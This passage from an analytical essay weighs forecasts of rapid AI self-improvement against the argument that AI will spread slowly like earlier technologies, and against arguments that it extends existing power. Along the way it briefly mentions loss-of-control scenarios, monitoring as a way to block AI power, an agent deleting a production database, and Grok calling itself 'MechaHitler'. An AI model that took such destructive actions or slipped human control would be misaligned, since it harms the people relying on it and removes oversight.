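The feedback model shows which reactions would make the most difference. A policy that halves $k$, perhaps by limiting chips, makes every remaining doubling take twice as long but leaves $s$ unchanged. On the path with $s$ at 1.2, it would extend the time left after the tenth doubling from about 1.9 years to 3.9. If a rule instead required a two-month outside review before each doubling, no doubling could take less than two months, so growth could still be fast but could not go through infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

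Defenders of the discontinuity framing can answer that a reaction only helps if it is large enough and early enough, and that some reactions make things worse. A letter doesn't slow anything by itself, and a government alarmed by a rival's progress may pay its own companies to go faster. These are fair reasons to forecast a weak or even harmful response, but a forecast about how people will react needs its own evidence. Wider public resistance could also change the result.

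### When the date passes

Good expected that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. None did, but his argument survived because its premises don't specify a date. A forecaster can therefore easily postpone the event every few years and remain just as confident. The *AI 2027* team has also changed its dates since publication.

How much confidence a forecaster should lose when a predicted event hasn't happened depends on how precise the forecast was. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance that runaway self-improvement will begin within three years, spread evenly at 20% a year. If two years pass without it, that 60% should fall to 33% for the remaining year, and the person can't simply start a new three-year forecast at 60%. If another person spreads the same 60% evenly over ten years, the chance after two years without it is still about 55% for the remaining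 eight.

The best defence of changing a predicted date is that new evidence arrived, and new evidence can also justify an earlier date. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's estimate puts the acceleration several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. If the estimate is right, people who expected slow automation should revise their forecasts substantially. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with its competitors, those who shortened their timelines in November should lengthen them again.

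## Test an argument that AI will spread like earlier technologies

If METR is right that AI research at Anthropic now moves at about twice its old pace, Narayanan and Kapoor would still change few of their forecasts about jobs, hospitals or courts, since they think the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. To test their argument, we have to look at how people use AI.

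### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their four-stage model from diffusion of innovations theory, which sociologists developed by studying how farmers, doctors and others took up new methods. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products. In *adoption*, a person, team or firm decides to use a product. In *adaptation*, organisations, laws and habits later change so that people can benefit from it fully. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give each stage an example, a way to measure it and some factors that limit its speed.

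| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Unreliable systems; too little experience of real use |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

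The pace of AI research matters little in this model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a technology needs two years of invention, three of product development, five of early adoption and twenty of adaptation. If AI made invention instantaneous, the total would fall only from 30 years to 28. Faster research would matter much more if AI also shortened the other stages, and the two teams disagree mainly about whether it will.

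The stages also affect each other. Narayanan thinks developers have learned most of what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. Companies with few customers have little to learn from, so slow adoption delays better products, which delays further adoption. This process took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI.

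### The sepsis tool and the doctor's chatbot

Their own evidence of slowness comes from high-stakes decisions. With colleagues, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on regression, a statistical technique many decades old, and none used transformers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's best example of why caution makes sense comes from hospitals. The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to the essay, one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors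 had already made, which is useless as a warning.

The AI Futures Project replies that such tools belong to the 2010s. A hospital had to hold meetings about the sepsis tool, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor can consult ChatGPT without any of this, and the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. It concludes that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. One of its examples is xAI, which released an untested update to Grok in 2025. The chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler" and the company briefly withdrew it, but people started using it again as soon as it returned.

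Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in that survey also used AI, but the figure included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures come from different questions, so neither refutes the other, but a reader could easily find a number to support either side.

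Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on who sets the pace of adoption. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, they asked American workers which of their main tasks they used AI for, then compared the answers with several well-known scores of how suitable each occupation is for AI. Individual scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more.

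Both teams are therefore right about some workplaces, because bold individuals can determine how quickly AI is adopted where nobody needs permission, while cautious institutions determine it where somebody does. The AI Futures Project can accept this and still expect rapid change, because its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in American defence contracts with four AI companies in 2025. But a contract shows only that the military intends to use AI, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot every day may be using it only for minor tasks such as editing emails.

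### Why electric factories took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little.

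The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners then needed new buildings, new kinds of supervision and workers who could make more decisions. Nobody knew the best arrangement beforehand, so each industry had to experiment.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI needs much less of this, because it is general and in some ways humanlike. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, without rebuilding the office. This is a real difference from a dynamo, but the first electric motors also fitted into existing factories, which is partly why they changed so little. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot may be at the same stage. To gain much more, it might have to reconsider who checks documents, what it charges for and which documents it needs at all. To shorten the delay, AI would have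 to help redesign the firm, which is harder than fitting into it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who influenced Narayanan and Kapoor's model, made a similar argument about countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that economic leadership depends more on spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than on inventing them. Before the First World War, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools more widely. Japan later challenged the United States in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not spread computing through its economy as widely.

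There have been only a few such contests between great powers, and the countries differed in many other ways. The AI Futures Project could also argue from Ding's explanation that if diffusion was slow because engineers were scarce, an AI system that can do much of an engineer's work could make it faster.

### Capability without reliability

An AI system can be very capable and still too unreliable to use without supervision. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan presented tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. His team measured whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it still works after small changes in its surroundings, whether it detects its own failures, and whether those failures are recoverable. Deleting a company's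 production database, for example, is a failure that is hard to recover from.

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 insurance claims with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds on certain kinds of claim, which make up 700 of the total, the insurer can automate those and give staff the other 300. If it has a 30% chance of failing on any claim, staff have to check all 1,000, and the insurer may save nothing. An agent that fails at random but reliably recognises its failures would be nearly as useful as the first agent. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between failing on predictable kinds of task and failing at random.

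He concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without supervision. This would explain why AI has so far mostly helped workers instead of replacing them.

Software engineering, where adoption has been especially fast, shows another limit. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. Coding was only about a third of the total. If AI makes that third ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

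The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to overcome many of these limits by learning from less data. That reply was weak for self-driving cars, which also need proof of safety, but it is stronger for offices. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, and that privacy worries limit what firms will share with AI companies. They infer that AI will have to learn separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. But a new employee usually picks up the unwritten rules of an office within months. AI systems that learned as efficiently could do so in thousands of firms at once, without any firm sharing its data.

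Some learning would still have to wait for events to happen. Narayanan notes that a new medical treatment often requires trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. A better learner might need fewer patients, but it would have to wait five years to see a treatment's five-year effects.

### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence focus on intelligence when power matters more. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, but people have gained enormous power through knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so better AI also makes its users more capable. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) presented Narayanan's case to a wide audience in October.

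Narayanan and Kapoor describe people losing control of AI in two steps, in which AI systems become more capable and then gain power from those capabilities. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, and want to block the second step by limiting what AI systems may do and by monitoring them. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can block that step for long, so they concentrate on alignment.

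The AI Futures Project thinks that avoiding the word "intelligence" makes the problem harder to see. It cites a half-serious paper that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size might mean height, weight or volume, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but not to the point about power. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or authority can do little until somebody follows the advice. But people do follow advice that keeps turning out to be good, and they tend to give a successful adviser more to do. Capability is different from power, but a forecaster needs some reason to think that people won't give power to capable systems.

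Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both is already close to what is possible. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since the best forecasters of the 2010s did better than the professional pundits of the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those gains came from better training and data, which human teams can also use. If an AI system consistently beat such teams over several hundred questions, this part of their argument would fail, but the distinction between capability and power would still hold.

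### What the surveys found

Both teams have argued about an American survey from August 2024, which found that 40% of adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey series has continued since then. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives the figures for August 2026, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the two earlier waves.

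| Date | Adults aged 18–64 who use it | Workers who use it for work | Share of work hours | Work time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 40% | – | 0.5–3.5% | – |
| November 2025 | – | 40.7% | – | – |
| May 2026 | – | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

Over two years, the share of work hours involving AI rose well above the top of the 2024 range, but that range was so wide that it is hard to say how fast the share grew. Steady exponential growth would bring AI into half of all work hours in about eleven more years if the true 2024 figure was 3.5%, or in about two if it was 0.5%. Growth might also slow long before then, as it usually does once the keenest users have joined.

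Most recently, however, the share of workers using AI for work fell by almost five percentage points between May and August 2026. The survey's waves have averaged more than 4,000 respondents, so ordinary sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Summer holidays or a change in who answered might have contributed, and one wave isn't enough to show that adoption has stalled.

These surveys also undercount the work that AI agents do alone, which will become more important. They count the hours that workers spend using AI, so an agent that works all night by itself adds almost nothing to the total. The estimates of time saved rely on workers' own judgement, which can be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

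Enthusiasts often emphasise how quickly people started using AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls the speed unprecedented and notes that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five to reach. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer was expensive, while anyone who already has one can try a chatbot for free. They concede that instant access probably sped up diffusion slightly, but they think it mainly makes AI's spread feel faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as it appears.

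The technology scholar Vinsel (2026) calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. Early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. This fits the finding by Bick and colleagues that adoption is "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do. Adoption could stall or keep spreading from here, because the remaining workers may have found that AI doesn't help them, or they may copy their colleagues next year.

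Firms report even smaller effects than workers do. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than the change *AI 2027* describes.

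Economists have reason to be cautious about weak early results, because firms often spend years retraining staff and reorganising before they benefit from a new technology. Measured productivity can stagnate or even fall during that time and rise later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the current figures fit both slow integration and the early part of such a curve. The electric factory followed the same pattern, so both framings can explain a period with few visible gains, but they differ on how long it should last.

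### Revenue, rewrites and output

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than the hours in the surveys. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

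Anthropic's revenue therefore rose by almost half at roughly the same time as AI use fell slightly among surveyed workers. Some of the growth probably came from foreign customers and from people who switched from competitors. Some may have come from agents working unsupervised, or from a small group of heavy users, which would support the AI Futures Project's point about bold adopters. $17 billion a quarter is about 0.2% of American output, so rapid growth could continue for some time before it had much effect on national statistics.

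A large software project in 2026 shows what the boldest adopters of AI can do. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun from another programming language into Rust in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that groups of AI agents working in parallel translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days, with two hostile reviews of each change. The result didn't compile at first, so Claude spent about twelve hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

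According to Willison (2026), the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic put the new version into its coding product in June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

This matters for the diffusion argument because old software often stops organisations from modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. If AI can cheaply replace old code, it can remove one of the barriers to diffusion they describe. But Bun was an unusually easy case. Anthropic owns it, Sumner knew the program thoroughly and used a model that was not yet public, and the new version only had to do what the old one did. An aviation authority would also have to prove that its new system was safe and retrain its controllers without stopping air traffic.

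Estimates for the whole economy are much less dramatic. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%. The extra spending was 1.3% of output, but most of it paid for imported equipment. The estimate rises to about 0.6% if it includes the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

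These numbers measure the money spent on building AI and the effect of higher share prices on demand, so they don't show that AI has had little effect on work. Furman left out any gains from using AI, where he sees signs of a small rise in productivity that are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

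Even the gain implied by workers' own estimates would be hard to detect at this level. If the 2.1% of time saved had turned entirely into extra output, it would have added slightly more than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, and ordinary swings in that growth are often larger. The current data are good evidence against a transformation that has already happened, but only weak evidence about one that might start in 2028.

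### "Unless and until"

Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", but he did not concede that recursive self-improvement would be enough. He distinguishes it from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence, and denies that any of the four implies another. A laboratory might announce self-improvement when it had only automated the testing of small changes to its models, which would be very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

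Narayanan even thinks today's AI may be good enough to transform the economy. The remaining work is to make it reliable, connect it to existing systems, give it the unwritten knowledge of each profession and change the rules that forbid its use. He expects this to take a couple of decades whether or not the models improve, so he sees no point in a race between countries to reach some capability first.

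Narayanan's doubts about capability have held up less well than his argument about diffusion. In July he thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, except in a few narrow areas. Carollo and colleagues list the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, among their examples of AI speeding up research. Narayanan could reply that he expects AI to do best at work that can be checked, such as proofs. Either way, we can infer little from a mathematical proof about how soon a hospital will reorganise its wards.

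The larger difficulty is that "unless and until" could excuse any failed forecast. If AI transformed the economy by 2030, a defender could say that the discontinuity had arrived and that the framework had been right until then. The joint statement with the *AI 2027* team reduces this problem by naming strong AGI as the condition. Stating in advance what the framework predicts once that condition is met would reduce it further. If AI systems took over nearly all AI research, Narayanan would be right about the causes of slow change if hospitals and courts still took decades to change. He would be wrong if they changed within three years, and the condition should not excuse the error.

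### Errors to look for

Arguments from diffusion often rely on a few slow precedents. Electrification is a good comparison, but people chose it as one partly because it spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) looked at 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with large differences between technologies and faster adoption of newer ones. Institutions can also move quickly when they have a strong enough reason. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, though vaccines normally take many years.

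The lesson of a precedent can also depend on when the account of it ends. Narayanan notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. That was true for decades, but teller jobs in the United States have fallen sharply since customers moved to online and mobile banking. He also notes that the number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform them. This growth shows that Hinton's timing was wrong, but not what a more reliable system would do to the profession.

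People also tend to overlook that AI can do some of the work of adapting to it, as the Bun project shows. Suppose adaptation takes twenty years, and half of that time goes to technical work such as replacing software and writing training material. If AI makes the technical half ten times faster, adaptation takes eleven years. To get below five, AI would also have to shorten the negotiations, trials and legal changes that make up the other half. A good forecast lists these tasks separately instead of applying one historical delay to all of them.

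Inferring that AI is safe because it spreads slowly is a more dangerous mistake. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they have spread to only nine countries in eight decades and take up almost none of the world's working hours. A few AI companies or criminals could likewise do a great deal of harm while most offices still used AI mainly for tasks like writing emails. Slow diffusion can even add to the danger if attackers adopt a new tool immediately and hospitals take years to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake. They write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can accept one without the other.

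Finally, the word "normal" can be too broad. Narayanan says AI is transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and he and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". The Industrial Revolution made economic growth many times faster, moved millions of people into cities and may have left many workers waiting decades for higher wages. If that counts as normal, someone could accept the label and still expect an upheaval larger than any in living memory. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would be much like 2025. That prediction is far more useful to a forecaster than the label because people will soon be able to check it.

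## Test an argument that AI extends existing power and profit

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how quickly AI will spread. Another kind of continuity argument is about who controls AI. People who make this argument expect AI to strengthen roughly the same companies and governments that have money and power now, whether it spreads in three years or in forty. If they are right, forecasters should pay at least as much attention to who owns the leading models as to what the models can do.

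### Models as markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses a great deal of information, so a baker can respond to a rise in the price of flour without knowing whether a drought or a war caused it. A large model condenses a vast amount of human writing, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly using the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

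Any such summary leaves things out, sometimes with serious results. Market prices may omit the damage from carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was growing. Large models are least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add in *AI as Social Technology* that this makes them worse at handling the problems of small groups, and that a model may give no sign that a situation is beyond its abilities.

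The argument about power is based on who owns the models. Writers and publishers need each other, but each earns more when the other charges less. A few companies own models that process nearly all the available writing at once, so they are well placed to keep the gains. Older systems had similar problems, and people responded with libel law, peer review and deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues point out that these safeguards took long and deliberate effort.

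The weaker part of their argument is the claim that large models are not agents. In March 2025 they wrote that scaling up current designs would not make them agents, though they allowed that some future AI system might be one. Since then, AI agents have translated Bun's half a million lines of code and run alignment experiments for two days at a time. These agents' knowledge still comes largely from human writing, but so does much of a trained engineer's. The comparison with markets helps explain who can charge for that knowledge, but it is much less useful for predicting what a model will do when somebody gives it a goal and a computer.

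### Wages in industrial Britain

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) apply the argument of their 2023 book *Power and Progress* to the British cotton industry. They argue that the direction of technology depends on the vision and power of the people who choose it. For example, an employer can buy software that replaces a clerk, monitors the clerk, or lets the clerk do something new. All three might raise profits, but they affect the clerk very differently.

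Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. The first spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which created well-paid work for hand-loom weavers, most of whom worked at home. Then factory owners began to install power looms. Hand-loom weavers' pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its purchasing power more than halved.

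The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he wrote that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in the gains from machines only if the new technology creates tasks in which an extra worker is valuable and workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. British workers had little power, because fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and the government stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Both conditions improved after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of job and workers gained votes and unions.

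The timing raises some doubt about how much of the weavers' misfortune came from the power loom. Their rates of pay had been falling since about 1800, but in 1813 Britain still had only 2,400 power looms, or about one for every 88 hand-loom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of hand-loom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, so overcrowding probably explains part of the fall in pay.

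Weavers were also only one group of workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) looked at the whole economy and found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Wages did catch up, but the delay was longer than most working lives.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes where the gains went in the meantime. Using better data on national output, he found slightly slower growth and no lasting fall in workers' share of income.

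| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 39% |
| Workers' share of national income, 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Workers' share of national income, 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |
| Profits' share, late 18th century to about 1860 | 20% to over 40% | 17% to 31% |

Most of the disagreement about shares comes from the choice of prices. Workers' share of income is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{wage} \div \text{price of output}}{\text{output per worker}}$$

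Allen had to divide wages by the cost of living because no good index of the price of British output existed in 2009, but Crafts had one. Suppose a weaver's weekly wage would buy either ten loaves or ten yards of cloth. If the price of cloth halves and nothing else changes, a weaver who spends everything on bread is no better off, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. If each weaver also makes twice as much cloth, wages take the same share of the firm's revenue as before, so the employer's share hasn't grown. Much of the benefit has gone to buyers of cloth, many of them abroad.

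Slow wage growth is therefore poor evidence that owners kept the gains. In Crafts's figures, profits still took a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that this history gives economists no precedent for AI cutting workers' share.

In Allen's model, new machines made capital more profitable, capitalists reinvested their profits, and wages rose once enough capital had accumulated. This explanation doesn't depend on who held power. A forecaster who follows Allen would expect wages to recover when investment catches up with the new technology, while one who follows Acemoglu and Johnson would expect this only if firms create new tasks and workers gain bargaining power. It is hard to separate the two explanations using the British record, because investment, voting rights and unions all grew in the same decades.

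### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

Other critics apply the argument to the discontinuity framing itself. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that people who discuss superintelligence treat it as inevitable, which leads the public to debate how to align it rather than which systems it wants. They also think the subject suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it causes human extinction, profits won't matter. Accountability for present harms could cost the companies money now.

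The charge of treating AI as inevitable fits some people better than others. It fits Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Müller and Spielkamp also cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, but in the article they cite, he calls for shutting down AI development, which would make little sense if he thought it was inevitable.

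They also criticise the arithmetic of *longtermism*, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A 1% chance of affecting a trillion future people counts as ten billion people, more than everyone now alive, so no present harm can outweigh it. That is a reasonable objection to one way of setting priorities. However, the scenario in *AI 2027* concerns people who are already alive, and a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today would mean about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

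Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks even calling AI "normal" concedes too much. In her November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argued that Narayanan and Kapoor still describe technology as moving in one direction, towards "progress". She drew on the historian David Noble, who studied how companies and the military shaped automated machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or write the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred the office method partly because it took control away from the machinists.

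Watters admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and they do argue that people can and should control AI. Her claim that those who fear superintelligence "vastly exaggerate" AI's abilities is also hard to defend after AI's recent results in mathematics. But she identifies a real weakness in arguments from diffusion. A researcher who plots an adoption curve will probably count a school that tried AI and rejected it as a late adopter, though the school's decision may be final. Forecasters should allow for lasting refusal, especially where refusing creates no competitive disadvantage.

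### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows what an argument about ownership can explain. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), its seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder questions through a single share that carries no right to profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

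Founders have long used special shares to keep control of their companies. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Someone who knew Facebook's history but nothing about language models could have guessed that Anthropic's founders would keep control of the company.

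The details fit less well with the idea that power follows profit. Amazon and Google hold shares with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no votes. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Anyone who uses this kind of argument should therefore check separately who receives the money and who makes the decisions.

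It also matters how free those decisions are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Even if the founders can outvote every public shareholder, they could still feel unable to slow down. The structure won't face a real test until safety becomes very expensive and the founders and trustees disagree about paying for it.

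### The dispute with the Pentagon

Military contracts have brought an AI company into conflict with a government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". It threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that, in making both threats, the Pentagon was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

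The Pentagon made the supply-chain designation in March. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

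Much of this dispute looks familiar. The government used its power as a customer, the company went to court, and judges interpreted laws on procurement and free speech. Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable. He offered to help improve them. The two sides were arguing over the terms on which AI would serve the state.

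The profit motive alone explains the dispute less well. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars, and it still hadn't given up its two exceptions. Its position may have helped it recruit staff or win other customers, but anyone who says so afterwards should explain why the same theory wouldn't have predicted that Anthropic would give in. It's also wrong to treat "the powerful" as one group with one interest, since the Pentagon and Anthropic were both powerful and used their power against each other.

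### Interested people can be right

Müller and Spielkamp may be right that talk of superintelligence benefits AI companies, but this doesn't show that the talk is false. Pfizer had billions of dollars at stake when it announced in 2020 that its Covid-19 vaccine worked, and the vaccine did work. Regulators dealt with the conflict of interest by examining the trial data.

A promoter's claim should usually count for little in either direction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of superhuman AI within five years, and then an AI executive says it is coming. If executives would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the chance rises only to about 33%. A statement that costs the speaker money is better evidence. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares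 worth most of his family's wealth. If people were four times as likely to make such a sacrifice when their warning was true as when it was false, the 30% would rise to 63%. Four times is probably too high, because a sacrifice mainly shows that the speaker believes the warning, and the speaker may still be mistaken.

Critics can reply that they mainly want to know how the claim affects budgets, laws and public attention, not whether it is true. Even a false belief can affect all of these. Farrell and Shalizi think claims about AGI helped to inspire the Trump administration's deep cuts to the civil service. If so, belief in AGI shifted power within the government before AGI existed. This is a good reason to study who spreads a claim, but it doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true.

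Arguments from motive also go wrong when they can explain any behaviour. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. If warnings of extinction were mainly a sales technique, one might expect them to be prominent in a document written to sell shares. A critic could answer that the company frightens politicians and reassures investors because both serve its interests. That may be true, but then stressing the danger and playing it down both count as evidence of the same motive. The critic's case would be stronger if they had predicted which the filing would do before it came out.

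### If owners no longer need people

The most serious objection is that ordinary people have had influence over the powerful because companies needed workers and states needed soldiers and taxpayers, and AI could remove that need. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days, whereas an army of obedient machines would not have refused. Amodei makes a related point in arguing against fully autonomous weapons, which he doubts would exercise the critical judgement of professional troops.

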